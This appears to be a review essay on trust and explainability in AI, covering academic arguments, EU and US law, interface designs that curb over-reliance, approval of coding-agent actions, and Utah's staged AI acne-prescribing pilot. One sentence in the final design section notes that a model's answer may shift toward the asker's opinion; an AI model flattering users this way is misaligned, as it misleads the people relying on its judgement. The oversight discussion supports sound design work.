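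Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, make the argument more general. Their example is a program that calculates chemotherapy doses. They argue that staff can justifiably believe a dose is right if a reliable process produced it, even if nobody can follow the process. Evidence of reliability comes from tests against known answers and experimental data, checks that the results aren't a quirk of the model, a history of successes and failures in use, and the judgement of experts. Adding a second program to explain the first doesn't remove the need for such evidence, because people then need a reason to trust the second program.

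This is convincing as an account of what people may reasonably believe, provided the evidence comes from the setting where the system is used. Durán and Jongsma themselves point out that a system can be more reliable in one hospital than in another.

A third argument is that people are opaque too. Hatherley and colleagues cite work by Zerilli and colleagues, who observe that people often mistake their own motives and invent reasons afterwards. London, in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, adds that professionals routinely overestimate their own judgement and undervalue statistical methods. Demanding a full account of an AI's inner workings would therefore be a double standard, since no doctor could fully account for her own. But a patient can ask a doctor for her reasons and check them against the facts, even if those reasons aren't what first led her to the diagnosis.

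### What a good record leaves open

Durán and Jongsma accept that a justified belief isn't enough to justify an action. Suppose a reliable algorithm warns that a premature baby is at increased risk of a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups believe the warning but weigh the risks differently. Durán and Jongsma conclude that doctors need to be able to explain the treatment options, rather than the algorithm, to patients.

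However, a system's recommendation may already include a judgment about which risks are worth taking. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, imagine a system that recommends a course of chemotherapy. The recommendation may depend on assumptions about how much pain is worth enduring for a longer life, and a patient who would disagree with those assumptions can't discover them from the system's accuracy. This is a good reason to disclose what a system is designed to achieve and to offer patients several options, as Durán and Jongsma also suggest, but it isn't by itself a reason to explain each output.

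The case for explaining individual outputs is stronger when the system may have the wrong facts. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) discusses COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 pieces of information. If staff enter each one wrongly 1% of the time, and the errors are independent, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error in their file (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). The tool could still be fairly accurate on average. But a defendant whose file lists four earlier arrests instead of one needs to know that the tool used this number and that it affected his result, because he may be the only person who can spot the mistake.

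People can have good reason to want an explanation even when a prediction is correct. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that a system that is right in every case needs no explanation in practice. That is true for a user who only has to decide whether to accept its answer. But someone refused a loan may want to know what to change before applying again, even if the lender correctly predicted that they would have defaulted. They may also have grounds to object if the prediction depended on something the law forbids lenders to consider, such as ethnicity.

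Responsibility depends less on explanations than critics often assume. Doctors are responsible for how they use MRI scanners, although few could fully explain how one works. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) compares people who use opaque systems to dog handlers. A handler can't inspect a dog's mind, but she can know its training and limits, and she is responsible for where she takes it. By the same reasoning, whoever decides to use an opaque system is responsible for that decision. If a patient is harmed, investigators may still need to find out whether the data, the software or the doctor caused the harm, which requires good records of what the system received and did.

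Accuracy figures are least helpful when a system has learned the wrong task. Wood gives the example of a targeting system that finds enemy vehicles reliably but takes no account of civilians nearby. In a well-known case from the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. One model, a list of readable rules, had learned that asthma lowers the risk. Patients with asthma did die less often in the data, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. But a hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to send home would have put those patients in danger.

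A defender of accuracy can rightly reply that the model did the task it was given, predicting who dies under the usual care, and that the hospital should have tested it for the decision it wanted to make. But someone first has to notice that the prediction and the decision require different tests. The researchers noticed because they could read the rules. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem, since those records contained the same pattern.

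A system can also become inaccurate later. Véliz and colleagues describe an algorithm that learns to predict severe cancer in patients who live near a toxic factory. After the factory closes, it keeps overestimating the severity of their tumours, and some have unnecessary surgery. Because these patients then do well, their outcomes don't reveal the mistake. Véliz and colleagues think only a randomised trial would reveal it, though if people could see that the model gave weight to the postcode, someone would at least ask why. Aspirin doesn't have this problem, because the way it works doesn't change over time.

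Hatherley and colleagues add that a diagnosis helps patients only if doctors act on it well, so a less accurate system that doctors understand might lead to better health. The first claim is well supported. In the Kenyan trial, for example, mostly sound advice did not measurably improve patients' outcomes. There is much less evidence that explanations would help doctors act on advice well. In many experiments, explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong advice.

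### Models that people can read

Rudin argues for using models that are interpretable by design instead of explaining opaque ones. She says an explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model completely could replace it. She also calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate, especially for data in tables with meaningful columns, such as age or blood pressure.

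Her main example is a model that predicts arrest within two years for three groups: men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three. On data from one Florida county, it was as accurate as COMPAS. This result is a strong argument against buying COMPAS, but it is weaker evidence that simple rules can match the best modern systems, because experts designed COMPAS by hand rather than training it on data.

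Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026) report a broader test in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*. Their system, TICL³, fits one weighted sum to a whole dataset. For each new case, it then finds up to 400 similar past cases and fits a second weighted sum to correct the first. A user can see how much each feature added to the score. The table compares its accuracy on four collections of datasets with that of other models, including the explainable boosting machine, an established interpretable model that adds up a separate curve for each feature.

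| | CC-18 | TabArena-Lite | TALENT | BeyondArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 (opaque) | 87.2% | 88.0% | 83.0% | 83.9% |
| TICL³ | 85.6% | 87.7% | 81.7% | 83.3% |
| CatBoost (opaque) | 84.9% | 86.6% | 79.9% | 82.4% |
| Explainable boosting machine | 84.0% | 86.5% | 77.9% | 82.5% |
| Logistic regression | 76.4% | 80.6% | 73.8% | 78.0% |

Across 386 evaluations, TICL³ was 1.1 percentage points less accurate than the best opaque model, which means 11 more errors per 1,000 cases. To make up for that, people who read the model would have to use the extra information to correct at least 11 more errors per 1,000 cases than they introduce.

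TICL³ is also less transparent than it sounds. An opaque model chooses the similar cases and supplies the predictions that the weighted sums approximate, so users can see how the features add up but not why the model chose those cases. On ten of the datasets, the first weighted sum alone was right 76% of the time, and adding the correction, which relies on the opaque model, raised this to 90%. The researchers also limited each training set to 1,600 rows, and different models might do better on larger ones.

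The performance gap between interpretable and opaque models varies a good deal between datasets. In *XNNTab* (2025), logistic regression scored 0.358 on one dataset where an opaque model scored 0.974, on a scale from 0 to 1 that reflects both missed cases and false alarms. A newer interpretable network scored 0.955 on that dataset, but on another it scored 0.878, compared with 0.942 for an opaque model. Interpretable models can also take longer to train. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce the simplest models were much slower to train.

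Rudin's claim therefore holds up fairly well for data in tables, if developers choose the right interpretable model. It is much harder to apply to a language model that reads a patient's notes, because nobody has built an interpretable model that does the same work as well.

This limits what Rudin's policy proposal would achieve. She suggests banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable one performs as well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) predicted that such a rule, with the burden of proof on the organisation using the model, would make opaque models rare in high-stakes decisions. That might happen in credit scoring or criminal justice, but a hospital could easily show that no interpretable model matches its diagnostic language model. Her weaker proposal, that organisations report how accurate interpretable alternatives are, would be useful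 in both situations, because people could see what they were giving up.

### Is explainable AI a mistake?

Afroogh and colleagues criticise the whole project of explaining opaque systems to users after the fact. They argue that it rests on five false assumptions:

- Users need to know how a system works inside in order to trust it.
- AI reasons in roughly the way people do.
- Both people and AI gain knowledge largely by computing over data.
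- AI can form reliable knowledge without continuing feedback from experts.
- Explanations help users trust a system to the right degree.

The evidence against the first and last is good. People often trust systems they don't understand, and explanations often don't help them recognise errors. Afroogh and colleagues cite a study of 457 clinicians in which a biased AI with explanations reduced diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The bias, rather than the explanations, may have caused the fall, but the explanations didn't prevent it.

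The other three criticisms are weaker because researchers can explain a system without making those assumptions. For example, a map of the pixels that influenced a prediction can be accurate even if the system works nothing like a radiologist.

Afroogh and colleagues also argue that explaining one model with another is self-defeating. If the second model matches the first completely and people can understand it, they say, the first was never a black box. If it doesn't match, a third model has to explain how the two are related, then a fourth, and so on. Neither half of this argument works. A complete, readable substitute for an opaque model would be a success, and people could use it instead. A partial explanation doesn't need a third model, because researchers can test it by changing the input and running the original system again. The explanation only has to be right about what the user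 needs to know.

They recommend that experts verify and certify systems instead, much as regulators approved paracetamol before anyone fully understood how it works. For systems made up of several AI agents, they also want detailed logs that nobody can secretly alter. These proposals are sensible, but certification, like any other evidence about average performance, can't show whether a particular decision is right, so it wouldn't help the defendant with the wrong number of arrests in his file.

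Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, makes a more ambitious argument about large language models (LLMs). In the 1980s, programmers built *expert systems* by interviewing specialists and writing down their knowledge as if-then rules. These systems worked in some narrow fields but never became generally capable. Cheng argues by contradiction:

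1. Suppose people could fully explain a language model.
2. There would then be a set of readable rules that described its behaviour on every input.
3. Such a set of rules would amount to an expert system.
4. But expert systems have proved weaker than language models.
5. So no set of readable rules can cover everything a language model does, and its valuable abilities are the ones that the rules leave out.

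The fourth step is about the expert systems that people managed to write by hand. Their failure doesn't show that every set of rules would fail, including a much larger set that researchers might extract from a trained model. The conclusion also goes too far, because some of a model's valuable abilities may be explainable even if nobody can explain everything it does. For example, the strategy that people learned from a machine in the experiment by Brinkmann and colleagues fits in one sentence.

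Cheng is more persuasive about complete explanations. Skilled people often can't put what they know into words, and a language model's abilities may depend on too many interacting numbers for anyone to summarise without losing something important. But few people who ask for an explanation want a complete one. Someone contesting a decision needs the facts that changed the result. Cheng agrees that partial explanations can be valuable, especially for safety.

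### What the law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on people. Where it allows such decisions, people can usually demand human review and contest the result. Article 15 also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Rudin complained that it wasn't clear whether an explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model.

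In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice clarified what explanation people are owed for an automated decision (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court ruled that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. The court suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the credit company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to give the information to a regulator or court, which then decides what she may see.

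This is a duty to describe what the system did, so a plausible story that doesn't match the real procedure would not satisfy it. The duty applies however accurate the system is, so a credit company can't refuse to explain a score on the grounds that its scores are usually right. The court's suggestion amounts to a counterfactual explanation.

These rules cover only automated decisions, which is their main gap. They don't apply when a doctor considers an AI's advice and then decides for herself. But companies can't always avoid the rules by having a person make the final decision. In 2023, the same court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

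The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for systems that it classes as high-risk:

- **Article 13** requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and the known circumstances that could create risks. They must describe any features that help explain the output only where this is applicable.
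- **Article 14** requires that people be able to oversee the system, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of *automation bias*, which the act describes as a tendency to rely too much on a system's output.
- **Article 86** gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that harm their interests, and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR's rules, it also covers decisions that a person makes on the basis of an AI's output.

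Article 14 addresses automation bias, but experiments have also found that clinicians often reject correct advice from a more accurate system. A warning about automation bias might make them reject more of it. The right to an explanation in Article 86 covers only uses on a list that includes credit scoring, hiring and emergency triage. It would normally exclude an AI that diagnoses cancer, because such a system would count as high-risk under the rules for medical devices instead.

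Whether these duties apply in December 2026 depends on whether the EU adopted a delay that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. Under the act's original timetable, they would apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to AI in products such as medical devices a year later. The proposal would postpone the high-risk rules, including Articles 13 and 14, until December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses and August 2028 for products. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it depends on the same definition of a high-risk system. The current version of Article 113 contains the applicable dates.

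In US law, by contrast, an explanation can help exempt medical software from regulation. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises health professionals doesn't count as a medical device if it meets several conditions. One is that professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the recommendations themselves. Software that analyses medical images or advises patients directly can't qualify. If such a product counts as a medical device, its maker may have to show the Food and Drug Administration that it is safe and effective, but the act doesn't require the product to explain each result.

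The US approach is therefore consistent with London's argument for some products, since an opaque system can reach patients if the evidence for it is good enough. The exemption is harder to defend for a system that outperforms its users, because it relies on doctors being able to judge a recommendation when they can see the basis for it. They can't always do so, as shown by the physicians who accepted wrong advice because it came with citations.

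## How should a deployed system be designed so that trust fits its reliability?

The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems. The organisation that deploys one still has to decide what those people see, what users learn before they start, when advice appears, which actions need a person's approval, and when to give the system more autonomy.

### What to publish, and for whom

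A hospital that buys an AI system needs to know how well it does the hospital's own task, which may differ from the task its developer tested. Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model*, propose a scorecard that rates a system on five dimensions, including performance, robustness and usability. Each dimension has four levels. For performance, they are roughly these:

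1. Nobody knows how well the system does the task.
2. Its performance is known on at least one similar task.
3. Developers have tested it systematically on the task itself and estimated some of the uncertainty.
4. They have tested everything relevant to the task, and have also measured how well people do the job with the system.

A high level means the developer knows how accurate the system is, even if the accuracy is poor. If developers have tested an app only on clinic images of moles, it is at level 2 for patients' phone photos, whatever its score. The fourth level matters because a system's own score may be a poor guide to its users' results. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, for example, doctors with access to GPT-4 did much worse than GPT-4 alone. Steinmetz and colleagues applied the scorecard to two systems but didn't test whether it improves anyone's trust.

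Developers, users and auditors need different information about a system. For *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people at a large technology company who had built systems in which several AI agents work together. The interviewees wanted detailed traces for developers, plain summaries and clear limits for users, and documentation for auditors. One pointed out that companies list everything a product can do but very rarely what it can't.

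Stated limits are most useful when users can compare them with their own situation. Google PAIR's design guide *Explainability + Trust* gives the hypothetical example of a plant-identification app whose training examples are 75% from North America and 25% from South America. A hiker in Kenya who reads this has good reason not to eat a plant on the app's advice, and she would not have learned that from an overall accuracy figure.

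### Prompts that make people think

Designers can also try to stop people from accepting advice automatically. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three ways of doing this with 199 people, in a task about cutting carbohydrates from meals. Some participants had to answer before they saw the AI's advice, some had to ask for it, and some had to wait for it. These *cognitive forcing functions* reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing the advice and an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a company that chose designs by customer satisfaction would tend to reject the most effective ones. The designs were more helpful to people who enjoy effortful thinking.

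*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) tested other methods with a language model. About 400 people answered two LSAT questions and estimated how many beans or sweets were in two jars. They answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. One group saw only the advice, and a second also saw a reminder to verify it. For a third group, the interface highlighted words to which the model had given a low probability. The fourth group read an argument that supported an answer without stating it, so they had to work out the answer themselves.

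The first two numeric columns show how people responded to advice on LSAT questions that conflicted with their first answer. The last two apply those rates to 100 disagreements, assuming the person is right whenever the AI is wrong.

| | Followed right advice | Resisted wrong advice | Correct if AI is right in 50 | Correct if AI is right in 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 44% | 55 | 64 |
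| Reminder to verify | 71% | 56% | 64 | 70 |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 62% | 57 | 53 |
| Answer left out | 58% | 63% | 61 | 59 |

Highlighting looks slightly helpful when the AI is right in half of the disagreements, roughly as in the experiment. With a much stronger AI, people who behaved the same way would give 11 fewer correct answers per 100 disagreements, because they would reject more good advice. The drop in how often people accepted correct advice could be due to chance, and people might respond differently to a stronger system. Still, researchers who test a warning on an AI that is often wrong could recommend one that harms users of an AI that is usually right.

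Only the reminder significantly improved people's ability to tell right advice from wrong, and only on the LSAT questions (*p* = .04). Bo and colleagues made 12 such comparisons, so one significant result could easily be due to chance. They warn that people may learn to ignore a message that never changes, and their participants saw the reminder only four times. All three methods made people rate the advice as less helpful. On the LSAT questions, people's confidence rose more after wrongly following or rejecting advice than after making the right choice.

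A prompt can be more specific than a general reminder. Google's guide describes a running app that warns users after 6 p.m. that its route recommendations don't include street light data, so runners know what to check for themselves. The guide also suggests explaining more when more is at stake. A navigation app needn't explain its arrival time for a daily commute, but it could tell someone driving to the airport that its traffic data refreshes only once an hour. Google hasn't backed these suggestions with experiments, but they address the cases where a user has the best reason to override a stronger system, because the user has information the system lacks.

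### When advice should appear

In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, even the group given plain advice had to answer before seeing the advice, which itself prompts people to think. People who see the advice alongside the question may rely on it much more.

Having people answer before they see the AI's advice gives the deployer a record of what they would have done without it, but it takes time and may make people stick to their first answer. The record may also be misleading, because people may try less hard when they know advice is coming, as clinicians possibly did in the kidney trial. A hospital could ask doctors to answer first in a random tenth of cases, so that it can keep comparing them with the system without slowing every consultation.

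Making people ask for advice also has a drawback when the system is better than they are, because a doctor who is confident in a wrong diagnosis is unlikely to ask. An alert can reach her without a request, as in the Kenyan trial, though the clinical officers there often disregarded good advice.

### What an agent should show

An AI agent takes many actions in a row, so its users need to follow its work as well as judge its final answer. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) treats agents as teammates and distinguishes two kinds of information they should provide. *Display transparency* is a live view of what the system is doing. *Explainability* covers the reasons for a past action or recommendation. When time is short, people must rely mainly on the live view because they can't stop to read a long explanation.

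A good live view shows what the agent is doing and its goal, its reasoning, and what it expects to happen next, including how uncertain that is. The review describes an experiment by Mercado and colleagues that added these layers one at a time. Adding the agent's reasoning increased correct use of its advice by 11% and correct rejection by 12%. Adding uncertainty increased correct use by only another 2%, but correct rejection by another 14%. Participants therefore became better at rejecting wrong advice as well as accepting right advice, whereas in many of the experiments on explanations, people accepted more of both.

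Some studies found that showing uncertainty increased people's workload, and others found that it didn't. It can also slow decisions. Researchers disagree about when people should receive information about a system. Some favour a live view because users' knowledge goes out of date when a system keeps learning. Others think busy operators can't use a live view and should learn about the system in training and in reviews afterwards. The National Academies left open whether a display should be continuous or appear only on request.

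For an agent that works unattended for hours, the record it leaves matters more than the live view. One of the builders interviewed by Naik and colleagues wanted a log of what information each agent fetched and why, how it chose its tools, and how the agents interacted. He said developers usually think about this only when something goes wrong. Another described a "catch-22" in which transparency is crucial for long-term trust, but customers first want proof that the system works. With thirteen participants from one company, the study can't show how common these attitudes are. But developers can only reconstruct a failure from a log if the system was already keeping one, so they have to build logging in before customers ask for it.

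### Approving what an agent does

The most direct way to control an agent is to make it ask before it acts. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of these requests. That figure doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are probably safe. As with any agreement rate, interpreting it requires knowing which requests people reject. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and ten of them are harmful. A careful reader might reject those ten and 20 others that they want done differently. Someone who rejects 30 at random would also approve 97%, but would probably stop none of the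 harmful ones.

Anthropic has since made auto mode, which lets Claude act without asking for approval each time, the default on several of its plans. It reports that auto mode did at least as well as manual review on every measure it tested. It also says that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, although early adopters may differ from other teams in other ways. Anthropic benefits when people let its agent do more, so independent tests would be valuable.

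Many users had already stopped approving each step. In an earlier Anthropic study, new users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder. Among people with at least 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%, and the rate at which users interrupted Claude rose from 5% to about 9%, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki. Experienced users may therefore be letting the agent work and stopping it when they see a problem, instead of approving each step. They may also interrupt more often just because they can no longer refuse an action beforehand. And people who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to continue, so their habits may have differed from the start.

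Interrupting an agent works only if the user notices the problem in time and can undo the damage. Designers can make better use of people's attention by letting the agent work freely on a copy of the files and requiring approval for the few actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting records, spending money or sending a message. People are more likely to read approval requests if they see three a day rather than 300.

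### Giving a system more authority in stages

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot that gradually reduces human control over a medical AI. An app from Nolla Health asks adults about their medical history, scans their faces and prescribes treatment for mild to moderate acne. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the app can choose from only eight creams and gels. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* adds that some patients can't use it, including those who are pregnant or have a weakened immune system.

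The pilot has three stages:

| Stage | Patients | What doctors check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Every prescription, before the pharmacy receives it |
| 2 | Next 400 | Every prescription, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | A sample of at least 10%, plus every escalation or side effect |

Accounts differ on how often doctors will check the final sample. The Pulse of NH's *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which quotes the company, reports monthly checks, while KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* reports weekly checks.

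Nolla needs written approval from the state to move to the next stage. Its prescriptions must match the doctors' judgement at least 95% of the time, with no serious adverse events. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), the app must also catch every "hard stop", a patient it should send to a doctor instead of prescribing the drug.

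Utah's conditions are better than the advice in Google's guide to automate more "when trust is high, or risk of error is low", because they require evidence about the system rather than users' trust, which can be high without good reason.

### How much a clean record proves

The *rule of three* gives an approximate upper limit on a system's error rate after a run of correct results. If doctors check *n* independent cases and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. This is because a system with error rate *e* has a (1 − *e*)ⁿ chance of making no errors in *n* cases, and that chance falls to 5% when *e* is about 3/*n*.

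If doctors found no errors in Nolla's first 100 prescriptions, the error rate would probably be below 3%. After 500 without an error, it would probably be below 0.6%. But the app would still meet the pilot's 95% target if doctors disagreed with five of the first 100 prescriptions, and the long-run rate of disagreement could then be as high as about 10%.

The evidence about hard stops is much weaker, because it comes only from patients who should trigger one. Suppose there are five such patients among the first 100 and the app catches them all. An app that misses 45% of such patients would still have a 5% chance of catching all five. (This figure comes from the exact formula, because the rule of three is too rough for so few cases.) To be confident that the app misses fewer than 3%, the company would have to test it on about 100 such patients. It could do this before launch with past or invented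 cases. Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases in advance (KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*), but only those that should have triggered a hard stop count toward the 100.

Agreement with doctors is also an imperfect measure of accuracy. Doctors who see the app's prescription before they judge it may approve it too readily, as users do with coding agents. Asking some doctors to choose a treatment without seeing the app's choice would give a fairer comparison. If the app became much better than its reviewers, it could miss the 95% target because of its greater accuracy. A system that is right 98% of the time must disagree with a doctor who is right 90% of the time in at least 8% of cases, so it could not reach 95% agreement with her independent judgement. Testing that system requires a better standard,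 such as an expert panel or patients' later outcomes.

The rule of three also assumes that future cases resemble those already checked. A clean record with adults would be weak evidence of how the system performs with 13-year-olds, whom Nolla's adviser hopes to include eventually. New phone cameras or a new version of the model could also change the error rate. After a change like that, the company should go back to checking every case for a while.

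An earlier Utah pilot dealt with part of this problem. It lets an AI from the company Doctronic renew existing prescriptions, but Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that doctors must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. A good record with blood pressure pills therefore doesn't allow the AI to renew antidepressants unchecked. About three months into the pilot, doctors were still authorising every renewal, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office had heard of no serious safety incidents but did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

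Random samples can easily miss a new problem. Suppose Nolla's app writes 1,000 prescriptions a month, ten of them wrong, and doctors check 100 at random. Each error has a 90% chance of being missed, so there is a 35% chance that all ten are. Doctors could find problems sooner by also checking more cases from small groups of patients and from the weeks after each software update. FOX 13 News' *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that Utah is also setting up a network of outside evaluators. The evidence therefore won't have to come only from the companies.

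### Three designs

How to design a system well depends on whether users can do the task themselves, can only check the result, or can do neither. The three designs below apply the evidence to one example of each case, but nobody has tested any of these designs as a whole.

An emergency department has an AI that diagnoses patients more accurately than its doctors. Before using it, the hospital tests it on records of its own past patients. During the first few months, each doctor enters a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, along with any important facts missing from the record. The AI receives those facts but not the doctor's diagnosis, because a model's answer may shift toward the opinion of the person asking. If the two disagree, the screen shows the AI's confidence and how often it was right in past disagreements about similar patients. The doctor can still override it, but has to note why.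 If she can't point to a fact the AI lacked, and a mistake would be dangerous, she orders a test that would distinguish between the two diagnoses or asks a colleague. After a few hundred disagreements, the hospital can work out which kinds of reason usually led to correct overrides and tell its doctors.

The office manager of a charity wants to replace a payroll spreadsheet with a program. She can't write code, but she can tell whether a payslip is right. An AI agent writes the program using a copy of the data, so it doesn't need her approval for ordinary steps. It then recalculates last year's payslips for all 50 employees. If all 600 match the ones she knows to be correct, the rule of three gives an error rate below 0.5%, though this is too optimistic because each person's payslips are much alike from month to month. Perhaps nobody took parental leave or joined mid-month last year, so she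 works out a few such cases by hand and tests those too. For the next three months she runs the program alongside the spreadsheet. After that, the program prepares the payments, and she approves them on a screen that compares each total with the previous month's, so a sudden doubling of the payroll would be hard to miss.

A patient who photographs a mole can neither diagnose it nor check the app's diagnosis, so her trust has to rest mostly on testing done before she uses the app. Suppose one in 200 of the moles that people photograph is a melanoma. An app that called every mole harmless would be right 99.5% of the time, and doctors who checked 300 of its results at random would have a 22% chance of finding no mistakes. Outside evaluators should therefore test the app on photos of confirmed melanomas. If it flags all 300 in a test, it probably misses fewer than 1% of melanomas like those,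 so the test should include early melanomas, different skin colours and ordinary phone photos. The app should show the patient who tested it and how many melanomas it missed, and send unclear photos to a dermatologist. It should leave out heatmaps and written reasons, which would probably make her more likely to agree with it whether or not it was right. It should include a question about whether the mole has changed or bled, which she may know and a single photo can't show.
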